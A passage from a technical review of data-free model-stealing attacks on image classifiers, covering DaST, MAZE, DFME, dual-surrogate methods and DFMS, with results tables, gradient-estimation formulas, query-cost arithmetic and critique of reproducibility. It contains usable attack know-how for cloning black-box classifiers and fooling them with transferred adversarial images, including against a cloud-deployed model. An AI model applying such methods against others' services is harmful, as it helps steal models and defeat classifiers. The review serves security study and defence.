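Zhou and colleagues tested DaST on three targets:

- *MNIST.* The target was a network with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The surrogate had five.
- *CIFAR-10.* The target was VGG-16, a plain stack of 16 layers. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers.
- *Azure.* The target was an example digit classifier from a tutorial for Microsoft's cloud platform, which the researchers deployed as a web service. The surrogate again had five convolutional layers.

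They also trained a baseline surrogate on the real training images. The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks crafted on each surrogate. The perturbation column gives the average ℓ₂ size of the changes, as a range where it differed between surrogates.

| Target | Attack | Average perturbation | Baseline, trained on real data | DaST with probabilities | DaST with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
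| MNIST | FGSM | 5.40–5.41 | 59.72% | 69.76% | 35.74% |
| MNIST | BIM | 4.80–4.82 | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| MNIST | PGD | 3.98–3.99 | 37.93% | 53.99% | 23.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1.54 | 39.10% | 39.63% | 22.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 1.01–1.19 | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.02–1.10 | 35.40% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| Azure | FGSM | 5.25–5.41 | 77.96% | 96.83% | 98.21% |
| Azure | BIM | 4.72–4.81 | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
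| Azure | PGD | 3.88–3.99 | 59.23% | 90.63% | 96.97% |

These sizes are ℓ₂ distances over the whole image, not per-pixel maximums, but they can be roughly converted to per-pixel changes if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ₂ change of 4.81 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.17, or about 44 out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of 1.18 is equivalent to changing each value by 0.021, or about 5 out of 255. The MNIST and Azure attacks therefore made large, visible changes to simple images, while the CIFAR-10 attacks made changes that people barely notice.

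On MNIST, the surrogate trained with probabilities classified 97.82% of the test digits correctly, although its training included no real images. It also beat the baseline, a model trained on the target's own 60,000 images, on every attack. The advantage Zhou and colleagues report is less striking because DaST's surrogate learned from millions of the target's answers, while the baseline learned the same task without any. Training a surrogate on the real images with the target's answers would better compare generated images with real ones.

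When the target returned only labels, the MNIST surrogate's clean accuracy was 83.95%, and its untargeted attacks did worse than the baseline's. Access to probabilities mattered even more for targeted attacks. BIM attacks meant to produce a particular wrong digit succeeded 57.22% of the time with probabilities and 29.18% with labels, compared with 37.83% for the baseline.

The choice of attack made as much difference as the choice of surrogate. With the same surrogate on MNIST, BIM succeeded 96.36% of the time and PGD 53.99%, although both use the same update. PGD's changes to the images were about 17% smaller on average, which may account for much of the gap. A success rate for DaST is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its settings.

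### Successful attacks from an inaccurate surrogate

The oddest result was on CIFAR-10, where both surrogates were poor classifiers. The one trained with probabilities had a clean accuracy of only 25.15%, and the one trained with labels 20.35%; random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Yet BIM attacks using the surrogate trained with probabilities succeeded 59.71% of the time, about the same as the baseline's 59.18%.

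This match slightly overstates DaST's performance, because its BIM perturbations averaged 1.18 and the baseline's averaged 1.01. But with FGSM, DaST reached 39.63% and the baseline 39.10% at the same average perturbation of 1.54, so perturbation size cannot fully explain the match. A transfer attack needs the surrogate's gradient to point in a direction that harms the target, and a surrogate can provide such gradients even when it predicts the wrong class. With PGD, however, DaST did about six points worse than the baseline, even though its perturbations were slightly larger.

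For the target's owner, then, a surrogate's poor accuracy is not evidence of safety. The reported comparisons also include no test of how many of these images the target would misclassify after random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the surrogate and how much from the target's general fragility.

Label-only access roughly halved BIM's success rate, from 59.71% to 28.42%. The two surrogates differed in accuracy by less than five points, which is another sign that a surrogate's accuracy is not a reliable guide to attack success.

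### The choice of surrogate architecture

ResNet-50 was not the best surrogate for this target. Zhou and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, again with VGG-16 as the target, using VGG-13, a shallower version of the target, and ResNet-18, a shallower version of ResNet-50. All three surrogates in the table learned from the target's output probabilities.

| Surrogate | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Targeted BIM |
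|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 6.87% | 93.13% | 56.14% | 62.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.97% | 31.70% | 10.04% | 8.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.63% | 59.71% | 29.10% | 20.22% |

The BIM success rate was three times as high with VGG-13 as with ResNet-18, even though the ResNet-18 attack made larger changes (1.54 on average, compared with 1.18). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simplest model did best on CIFAR-10, but simplicity does not explain the results well, because ResNet-18 is simpler than ResNet-50 and did worse on all four attacks. VGG-13's resemblance to the target is at least as likely an explanation. The paper gives no result for a VGG-13 trained on the real CIFAR-10 images, which might have transferred just as well, so it is unclear how much of the 93.13% is due to DaST.

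The FGSM figure for VGG-13 is also strange. FGSM follows the same gradient as BIM but takes one large step, so a surrogate that allows BIM to succeed on nearly every image should not be the worst of the three for FGSM. The FGSM rate of 6.87% and the BIM rate of 93.13% add up to exactly 100%, which may be a coincidence, or someone may have entered a failure rate as a success rate. The paper also reports two different rates, 27.35% and 23.80%, for the same untargeted MNIST experiment with the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. These inconsistencies weaken the 93.13% as evidence for VGG-13, although the PGD and targeted results also favour it.

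On MNIST, the surrogate's architecture hardly mattered. Surrogates with three, four and five convolutional layers gave BIM success rates of 94.86%, 92.47% and 96.36%. The four-layer surrogate had the lowest rate, even though it had the same number of layers as the target. Architecture probably made little difference because the digits are simple and the perturbations were large.

An attacker cannot see the target's architecture, so they would not know in advance whether to expect a success rate of 32% or 93%. They could train several surrogates on the same generated images and try a few adversarial images from each on the target, but this takes more computation and some extra queries. The target's owner should test several surrogate architectures, including one closely related to their own model's, before treating a low success rate as reassuring.

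### The attack on the Azure model

Zhou and colleagues highlight DaST's 98.35% success rate against Azure in their abstract as evidence of a threat to real systems. The Azure experiment is the only one in which training the surrogate with labels worked better than training it with probabilities. The label-only surrogate had a clean accuracy of 90.75%, compared with 79.35% for the one trained with probabilities. The gap was wider in targeted attacks with BIM, where their success rates were 71.15% and 50.21%, respectively.

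Zhou and colleagues argue that the target was so simple that the extra detail in its probabilities led the surrogate to overfit the generated images. The lower accuracy on real digits is consistent with this explanation. But the pattern did not appear against their other targets, so it is no reason to expect that hiding probabilities helps an attacker.

The target classified only 91.93% of the test digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. Zhou and colleagues did not know what kind of model it was, but Microsoft's documentation suggests it was probably a logistic regression. Azure's *教程:使用示例 Jupyter Notebook 训练和部署图像分类模型*, a Chinese edition of a tutorial on training and deploying an image classifier, trains a logistic regression on MNIST. If the 2020 target was the same kind of model, the attack resembles the earlier one on Amazon's logistic regression.

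A linear target would also help explain why generated images worked so well. Logistic regression computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the pixels, using the same weights for every image, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Even a query that looks nothing like a digit therefore provides some information about how the model classifies real digits. A deep network's response to small changes varies from image to image, so queries far from the real data provide less information.

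The Azure experiment showed that the attack works through an ordinary web interface, without knowledge of the model behind it. It left open whether a commercial image classifier would be as easy to fool, and whether its operator would tolerate the 20 million queries. The researchers also ran the Boundary attack, a decision-based method, against the same model, and it succeeded on every image with similar perturbations and about 671 queries per image. The Azure model was therefore also easy to fool without a surrogate.

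### Attempts to repeat the results

Training a generator and a surrogate against each other is unstable. In the notes to their published code, Zhou and colleagues say results differ between machines even with the same random seeds, and that they do not know why training on CIFAR-10 is unstable. Of two CIFAR-10 runs they logged, one collapsed and the other reached a success rate of 80% after 50 passes of training. The published tables give a single figure for each setting, with no range over repeated runs, so differences of a few points between surrogates may be due to chance.

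Sun and colleagues reran DaST while testing their own method. With a VGG-13 surrogate and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded 32.45% of the time when the target returned probabilities and 19.34% when it returned only labels. The original DaST paper reported 56.14% for the same pair of architectures with probabilities. The two papers may have used different perturbation budgets, so the rerun does not show that the original figure was wrong. Sun and colleagues also stood to benefit if DaST performed poorly, though nothing suggests that they handicapped it.

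Their experiments covered more targets than the original paper did. The table shows the success rates of untargeted PGD attacks using DaST surrogates. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Data | Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 58.86% | 26.51% |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 54.82% | 29.22% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 59.62% | 35.81% |
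| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 50.28% | 25.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 32.45% | 19.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 42.77% | 23.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 27.39% | 17.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 26.18% | 17.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 28.81% | 16.28% |

Labels gave a lower success rate than probabilities against all nine targets, usually a little over half as high. This makes the Azure result look like an exception. Success rates were also lower on datasets with more classes, but still above zero.

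Sun and colleagues also compared DaST with Knockoff Nets, which they gave 4,000 real images almost unrelated to the target's classes. When the target returned probabilities, DaST did better against every target. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets reached only 21.36% with photographs of birds and 22.04% with photographs of places. When the target returned only labels, the two methods were about equal on two of the three MNIST targets. Generated images can therefore work better than a small, unsuitable collection of real ones. The comparison does not apply to an attacker with a large, varied collection like the one Atli and colleagues used.

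Other researchers had trouble getting this kind of training to work. In *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) report that earlier data-free methods built on GANs suffer from convergence failure and mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image. Kaede Shiohara, a master's student who reimplemented the method of Zhou and colleagues for a course in August 2020, could not reproduce the MNIST results. When trained using only the target's labels, the surrogate stalled at around 40% accuracy on real digits, less than half the published figure. One student's attempt is weak evidence against the paper, particularly as Shiohara had to guess settings such as the learning rate.

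In Shiohara's training curves for the run with probabilities, the losses of both the surrogate and the generator fell as intended, while accuracy on real digits stopped improving. Both losses depend only on generated images, so an attacker who watches them may believe that a failed surrogate is working. The attacker can test the surrogate by sending the target a few adversarial images made from real photographs.

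## Guiding the generator without the target's gradients

DaST trains its generator using only the part of the gradient that passes through the surrogate, because the attacker can't compute the part that passes through the target. The generator can therefore learn changes that shift both models' outputs in the same way and leave their disagreement unchanged. To avoid this, the attacker can estimate the missing part with extra queries, or train a second surrogate and use the disagreement between the two surrogates instead.

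### Estimating the gradient from extra queries

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction*, or DFME (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), independently used extra queries for zeroth-order gradient estimation, which works out a function's slope from its values alone. The attacker moves an image slightly in a random direction, queries the target again and measures how much the disagreement between target and surrogate has changed.

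The generator has millions of weights, far too many to test this way. But its gradient is the product of two parts: how the disagreement depends on the pixels, and how the pixels depend on the generator's weights. The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second part exactly. Only the first needs estimating, and for a CIFAR-10 image it has just 3,072 values. Write d(x) for the disagreement on image x, D for the number of pixel values, h for a small step and u₁ to uₘ for random directions of length one. The estimate is:

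ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ D · [ d(x + h·uᵢ) − d(x) ] / h · uᵢ

The factor D compensates for how little of the gradient a single random direction captures. Suppose an image has four pixels, so D is 4, and the true gradient is +0.80, −0.10, +0.02 and −1.50. Along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) the slope is −0.39. Multiplying the slope by D and by the direction gives an estimate of −0.78 for every pixel. Along (½, −½, ½, −½) the slope is 1.21, which gives 2.42, −2.42, 2.42 and −2.42. The average of the two estimates is 0.82, −1.60, 0.82 and −1.60. The first and last values are about right, but the middle two are badly wrong. Four perpendicular directions would recover the gradient exactly, but a CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 of them, and the two papers use between 1 and 20.

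Both papers apply the small step just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes pixel values into the range from −1 to 1, so no query falls outside the valid range. Rounding is a bigger practical problem. With h = 0.001, each of the 3,072 values changes by about 0.00002, while one brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.008 on this scale. A service that accepts only such files would round away nearly all the change, so results obtained with unrounded pixels may not carry over to it.

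### What a generator step costs

For each image, a generator step takes one query for the image itself and one for each direction, so m + 1 in total. A surrogate step takes one query per image. With B images per batch, N_G generator steps and N_S surrogate steps, each round costs:

B · ( N_G · (m + 1) + N_S )

Kariyappa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, ten directions, one generator step and five surrogate steps. Each round therefore used 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, 1,408 of them (69%) for the generator. A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,650 rounds. With a single direction, a round would use 896 queries and the generator's share would fall to 29%.

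MAZE also stores past queries and keeps retraining the surrogate on them, a technique called experience replay. This requires no additional queries and raised the surrogate's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

### The choice of loss

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ t_c · log(t_c / s_c), where t_c and s_c are the target's and the surrogate's probabilities for class c. The gradient of this loss with respect to the surrogate's logits, the raw values from which a network computes its probabilities, is s_c − t_c. This gradient shrinks as the surrogate improves, which leaves the generator little to learn from. For example, if the target gives a class 0.90, the gradient's size is 0.10 when the surrogate gives it 0.80, but only 0.01 when the surrogate gives it 0.89.

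DFME's loss instead sums the absolute differences between the two models' logits. The slope of each term is +1 or −1 however close the logits are. Truong and colleagues argue that gradients with respect to the image also shrink faster under the KL divergence, but concede that they cannot prove this rigorously without further assumptions. Their experiments support the argument, with the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 76.7% to 88.1% when this loss replaced the KL divergence.

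Most services return probabilities, so the attacker must first recover the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, but differs between images. Subtracting the average of the logarithms removes the constant:

v*_c = log t_c − (1/K) · Σₖ log tₖ

Here K is the number of classes. Suppose the true logits are 2, 0 and −2. The target returns the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their average, −2.14, from each one recovers the true logits. The method relies on the true logits averaging close to zero, which they did in all three architectures Truong and colleagues checked. Without the correction, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached only 73.2%.

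### How accurate the surrogates were

The table gives the surrogates' accuracy on real test images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The surrogates in the last column were trained on the target's outputs for random noise.

| Target's data | Method | Queries | Target | Surrogate | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% | 37.59% |
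| Traffic signs | MAZE | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 18.61% |
| SVHN | MAZE | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% | 77.68% |
| SVHN | DFME | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 10.0% |

The SVHN results are the weakest evidence for the generator's value, even though they look the most impressive, because training the surrogate on noise alone achieves most of the same performance. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate learns nothing from noise, so nearly all of its performance comes from the generator.

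MAZE's CIFAR-10 figure calls for some caution. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the method after its authors declined to share their code, and reached only 45.6% accuracy, with 20 million queries rather than 30 million. The KL divergence alone doesn't explain the low accuracy, because DFME reached 76.7% with it. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that their query counts leave out tuning, and accuracy can be sensitive to the settings chosen. An attacker without real test images would struggle to tune them at all.

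A few real images greatly reduce the number of queries the attack needs. In a variant called MAZE-PD, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 images from the target's training set and also trained the generator to imitate them. To reach 90% of the target's accuracy, the attack needed 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million on traffic signs, and 10 million instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10.

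### How good the estimate has to be

With one random direction and 3,072 pixel values, the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. It is still useful because, for a small enough step, the formula reverses the chosen direction if disagreement decreases along it, so the estimate never points against the true gradient. When Truong and colleagues randomly flipped the estimate's sign half of the time, the surrogate never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

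Using more directions gives a better gradient estimate but leaves fewer queries for training the surrogate. In DFME, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10.04 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues found that one direction was best on the easier datasets but hurt accuracy on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The two papers use different losses, which may explain the conflicting results.

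Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with the target's true gradients. These gradients improved accuracy by only 3.8% on average at reduced budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and the difference was negligible at 30 million. Better gradient estimates would therefore help the attacker little. Most of the possible saving in queries would come from not estimating the gradients at all.

### Replacing the target with a second surrogate

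Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, and Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, train two surrogates that start from different random weights. Each round has two stages:

1. The attacker adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement between the two surrogates. This takes no queries, because the attacker has both sets of weights and can compute the gradient exactly.
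2. The generator makes new images, the target labels them, and both surrogates learn from the same answers.

If the surrogates disagree about an image, at least one of them must disagree with the target. Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality, where S₁ and S₂ are the surrogates' outputs and T is the target's:

‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − T(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − T(x)‖

Suppose the target returns (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogates return (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). Measured by the sum of absolute differences, the surrogates are 0.4 apart, and they are 0.6 and 0.2 from the target, for a total error of 0.8. The attacker can compute the distance between the surrogates without querying the target, and the total error is always at least that large.

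Raising the left-hand side does not ensure that either surrogate is moving away from the target, although Beetham and colleagues say it does. If the generator finds another image with the same target output on which the surrogates return (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), the gap between them grows to 0.6, but the first surrogate is no farther from the target than before and the second now matches it exactly. The disagreement is useful for finding images on which the surrogates are wrong, but it does not measure the size of their errors.

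The guide seems to be good in practice. Beetham and colleagues compared their gradient and DFME's estimate with the gradient computed from the target's weights, and theirs was closer, particularly when the target returned only labels. In that setting, a tiny step rarely changes the target's label, so DFME's formula measures only how the surrogate's output changes, which the attacker could have computed exactly without querying the target. Using two surrogates avoids this problem because each returns full probabilities even when the target doesn't.

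### What the second surrogate gains

Dual Students keeps DFME's generator architecture and its ratio of one generator step to five surrogate steps. Each round takes five queries, 29% fewer than the seven that DFME needs with one direction. To reach 85% on CIFAR-10, Dual Students needed 6.43 million queries, 44% fewer than DFME's 11.56 million. This saving is larger than 29%, so the surrogates also seem to have learned more from the images. Dual Students needs extra computation to train a second model.

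The table compares the two methods' surrogates, with 20 million queries for the CIFAR datasets and 2 million for the others. Beetham and colleagues themselves adapted DFME to labels and chose the loss that suited it best.

| Data | Target | DFME, probabilities | Dual Students, probabilities | DFME, labels | Dual Students, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
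| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| Traffic signs | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

The gains are largest on clothing images when the target returns only labels, with accuracy rising by more than 31 points. On CIFAR-100 with only labels, both methods fail. Beetham and colleagues blame the generator's loss, which has no term to spread the images across the 100 classes.

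DisGUIDE adds such a term, along with experience replay, and turns one in eight generated images grey. With only labels from the target and 10 million queries, its surrogates reached 62.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the target's 77.70%. On CIFAR-10, with probabilities from the target, it matched DFME's 88.1% after 3.13 million queries instead of 20 million, and finished at 94.02%. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report results for the same recipe with a single surrogate, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the second surrogate. Comparing DFME with Dual Students isolates the second surrogate's effect better, and shows a smaller gain.

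Beetham and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the number of classes. Their surrogates gain an output whenever the target returns a new label. On CIFAR-10, with a target that returns only labels, accuracy was 74.95%, compared with 78.72% when the number of classes was known.

### Accuracy and transfer success

MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE report the surrogate's accuracy but no transfer attacks, although all three mention attacks on the target as a reason to copy it. Only Beetham and colleagues measured transfer. They attacked a CIFAR-10 target with a perturbation budget of 3/255, because at larger budgets success rates approached 100% and the methods were hard to tell apart.

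The table shows Beetham and colleagues' untargeted PGD results. It includes DFMS, the method from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, which uses unrelated images as a rough guide for the generator. They ran DFMS with synthetic pictures of random shapes.

| Attack crafted on | Accuracy, probabilities | PGD success, probabilities | Accuracy, labels | PGD success, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
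| DFME surrogate | 88.10% | 83.59% | 68.40% | 54.71% |
| Dual Students surrogate | 91.34% | 91.04% | 78.72% | 62.21% |
| DFMS surrogate | 88.51% | 81.97% | 79.61% | 72.40% |

For comparison, PGD succeeded 96.78% of the time with the target's own gradients, and 55.01% of the time with those of a model trained normally on the target's training data. Attacks from a DFME surrogate trained with only labels from the target succeeded about as often as attacks from the normally trained model, even though the surrogate misclassified almost a third of the test images. With labels only, the DFMS and Dual Students surrogates differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy but by ten in attack success.

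Beetham and colleagues attribute the advantage over the normally trained model to the millions of queries, which bring the surrogates' gradients closer to the target's. This is plausible, but as with DaST, the comparison lacks a surrogate trained on the real images with the target's answers. For the Dual Students attacks, the researchers used whichever of the two surrogates was more accurate, which favours the reported rates because an attacker without test images could not know which one that was. The rates for DFMS with probabilities are also harder to interpret, because the paper's supplement gives an accuracy of 83.02% instead of 88.51%.

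Comparing figures across papers is harder still, because the targets, budgets and surrogate architectures differ. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of published attacks on image classifiers can be compared.

### Signs of failure

When gradient estimates are too noisy, the generator does not learn to increase the disagreement, and its images are little more useful than noise. An attacker can test the estimator without querying the target by applying it to two models of their own, whose exact gradients they can compute. The target's owner, when simulating the attack, can compare the estimates directly with the target's true gradients. In both tests, the estimates should point in the direction of the true gradient on average, and using more directions should make them more accurate.

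When the generator stops finding images on which the surrogate and target disagree, the surrogate may have learned the target's behaviour, or the generator may be stuck. In the DFME experiments with the KL divergence, the gradients shrank and accuracy levelled off well below what the other loss achieved. Stored queries from earlier rounds can be used to check for this without querying the target again. If the surrogate still disagrees with the target's recorded outputs on those queries, low disagreement on new images suggests that the generator is stuck.

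Two surrogates can also agree on a wrong answer. If both return (0.2, 0.8) where the target returns (0.9, 0.1), their disagreement is zero, so the generator is not rewarded for making such images. Rosenthal and colleagues warn of this, though it did not happen in their runs, and suggest restarting with new random weights. Since the generator avoids images on which the surrogates agree, the attacker can check for this problem by querying the target on a few of them and comparing the answers.

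Even in a successful run, the surrogate's accuracy can depend heavily on when training stops. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and found an accuracy of 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. They attribute the swing to the constantly shifting mix of generated images. Rosenthal and colleagues had reported final accuracies within about one point of the best in each run, but their training schedule lowers the learning rate twice before the end, which may reduce these swings. If the target's owner cuts off an attacker early, the surrogate could therefore be much worse than the published figures suggest.

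## Keeping the generated images varied and relevant

Rewarding a generator only for disagreement between the surrogate and the target does not encourage varied images. Suppose the generator can make ten kinds of image, and the disagreement d is 2 for one kind and 1 for the other nine. DaST's generator minimizes exp(−d), which averages 0.34 over an even mixture but 0.14 over a batch of only the first kind. The loss is therefore lowest when the generator makes only that kind, which is mode collapse. Once the surrogate matches the target on those images, d falls and the generator switches to another kind. As the surrogate trains on the new images, it can forget what it learned from the earlier ones.

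The loss also does not push the generator toward realistic images. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like noise, so a search guided by disagreement alone is unlikely to produce anything resembling a photograph. Zhou and colleagues added the label-control loss because they expected an unconstrained generator's images to vary too little to train a surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues plotted training runs of DaST and DFME. In the DaST run, the generator's and surrogate's losses swung sharply, the surrogate's accuracy hovered around 10%, and its attack success rate gradually fell. In the DFME run, the surrogate's loss stayed near zero, but its accuracy and attack success rate stopped improving. The surrogate matched the target on almost all the generated images, so it had little left to learn from them.

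### Spreading the images across and within classes

The method of Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, keeps DaST's contest between generator and surrogate but changes the generator. Instead of a separate branch for each class, it has one network for all of them. The network turns each class number into a learned vector, from which it computes a scale and a shift to apply in each of its five enlarging layers. Training also includes three additions:

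- *Reconstruction.* A second network is trained to recover the random vector and the class number from the finished image. It can't do this if many random vectors produce the same image, so this term penalises collapse within a class.
- *Diversity between classes.* This term lowers the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for images of different classes. For outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) the similarity is 0.99, and for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) it is 0.22.
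- *Adversarial images.* In each round, the attacker also runs PGD on the generated images and trains the surrogate on the target's answers to both versions. The altered images lie close to the surrogate's decision boundary, but they need queries of their own.

The table shows how the success rate of untargeted PGD attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose with each added part.

| Parts so far | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
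|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 29.42% | 13.84% | 8.27% | 4.27% |
| + class vectors | 49.18% | 20.85% | 21.38% | 12.66% |
| + reconstruction | 55.21% | 24.91% | 26.31% | 15.99% |
| + diversity between classes | 62.82% | 28.20% | 31.27% | 19.94% |
| + adversarial images | 66.31% | 31.74% | 35.48% | 23.48% |

The class vectors brought the largest gain, but DaST already had its own way of controlling the class. In the same tests, DaST's success rate was higher than the third row's and lower than the fourth row's in every column, so the new method overtook DaST only after the diversity term was added.

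All 36 DaST figures that Sun and colleagues published are identical to those Wang, Yin and colleagues had already reported from these tests. Sun and colleagues almost certainly copied the figures instead of running DaST again, so the two papers provide only one independent check on DaST.

The advantage over DaST also depended on the surrogate. On the five CIFAR targets, the 2021 paper reported that its method was 4 to 13 points ahead of DaST. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author, compared the two methods again using a ResNet-34 surrogate for every target. On the same five targets, the 2021 method then ranged from 1.2 points ahead of DaST to 2.3 points behind.

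### Separate aims for generator and surrogate

Zhang and colleagues blame the contest itself. The attacker can't measure the disagreement's gradient accurately, so they no longer train the generator to increase it. They give it a random class label to aim for, and they reward it for covering all the classes. Write s_c(x) for the surrogate's probability of class c, ŷ for the requested label and p̄ for the surrogate's average output over a batch. Up to constant factors, the generator's loss for an image x is:

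L_G = −Σ_c ŷ_c · log s_c(x) − α · H(p̄), with H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c · log p̄_c

The first term rewards images that the surrogate assigns to the requested class. The second is the entropy of the average output, which is highest when the batch covers all classes equally. If the surrogate outputs (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for another, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the entropy is 0.69. If it outputs (0.9, 0.1) for both, the entropy is 0.33. Outputs of (0.5, 0.5) for both would also give 0.69, so the first term is still needed to produce recognisable classes. To vary the images within a class, the attacker also randomly moves part of each requested label's probability to the other classes.

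In each round, the attacker trains a new generator for ten steps, so a collapse in one round doesn't carry over to the next. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) also uses a temporary generator for each batch and stores the images so that the surrogate can keep training on them.

The surrogate learns from the target's answers as usual, but with extra weight on images where the two models currently disagree and on images whose PGD versions get the same label from both. Zhang and colleagues take a matching label on the PGD version as a sign that the two decision boundaries are already close there. Checking for this match takes an additional query per image, which the paper's count of 256 queries per round, the size of one batch, seems to leave out.

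The reported success rates are very high. The table shows untargeted BIM attacks on targets that return only labels, with a perturbation budget of 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Data | Queries | DaST | DFME, adapted to labels | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20,000 | 27.45% | 68.89% | 95.90% |
| SVHN | 250,000 | 28.94% | 36.82% | 76.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 34.43% | 42.07% | 99.22% |
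| CIFAR-100 | 250,000 | 39.86% | 47.26% | 91.31% |

The older methods make little progress with a small query budget. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 97.8% with about four million queries, about the same as the 98.0% their own method reached with 60,000, so the main benefit there is needing fewer queries. On MNIST, however, DaST reached only 38.58% and DFME 70.85% even with ten million queries.

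Against the Azure digit model, the new method succeeded on every image after 9,200 queries. The paper reports this as 0.46% of the queries DaST used, which assumes a total of two million. Elsewhere the paper gives DaST's total as 20 million, so the correct figure is 0.046%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the loss terms by removing them one at a time. Without the entropy term, success on CIFAR-10 dropped from 99.26% to 93.78%. Without the extra weight on disagreements it was 96.02%, and without the adversarial term it was 97.34%. These drops are small next to the 57-point lead over DFME, so something else must explain most of that lead. The cause could be ending the contest, using a new generator in each round or the generator's architecture, but the paper has no experiment that separates them.

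A later MNIST test by Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, found a much lower success rate for DFTA, which appears to be the method from Zhang and colleagues. With the same 20,000 queries and only labels from the target, its BIM attacks succeeded 33.97% of the time, compared with the original 95.90%. The two papers may have used different targets or perturbation budgets, but a gap this large is reason to repeat the experiment before relying on the higher figure.

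### Borrowing structure from unrelated images

The method in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, known as DFMS, also drops the reward for disagreement, but replaces it with a discriminator. The attacker first trains an ordinary GAN on images unrelated to the target's task. After some preparatory training of the surrogate, they alternate between two steps:

1. They adjust the generator so that its images resemble the unrelated ones and are spread evenly across the surrogate's classes. The second aim uses the same entropy term as in Zhang and colleagues' method. This step takes no queries.
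2. They send new images to the target and train the surrogate on the labels it returns.

In *Supplementary for Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) describe attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier using photographs from CIFAR-100 classes that CIFAR-10 does not contain, such as food containers and household furniture. They also tried overlapping computer-drawn shapes on a plain background, which require no photographs but can still teach the generator that images have edges and areas of even colour.

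The attack used about eight million queries on CIFAR-10, compared with four billion for an earlier label-only method. The paper measures the surrogate's accuracy. Beetham and colleagues measured transfer using the version with drawn shapes, which did best in their label-only comparison.

### Images near the decision boundary

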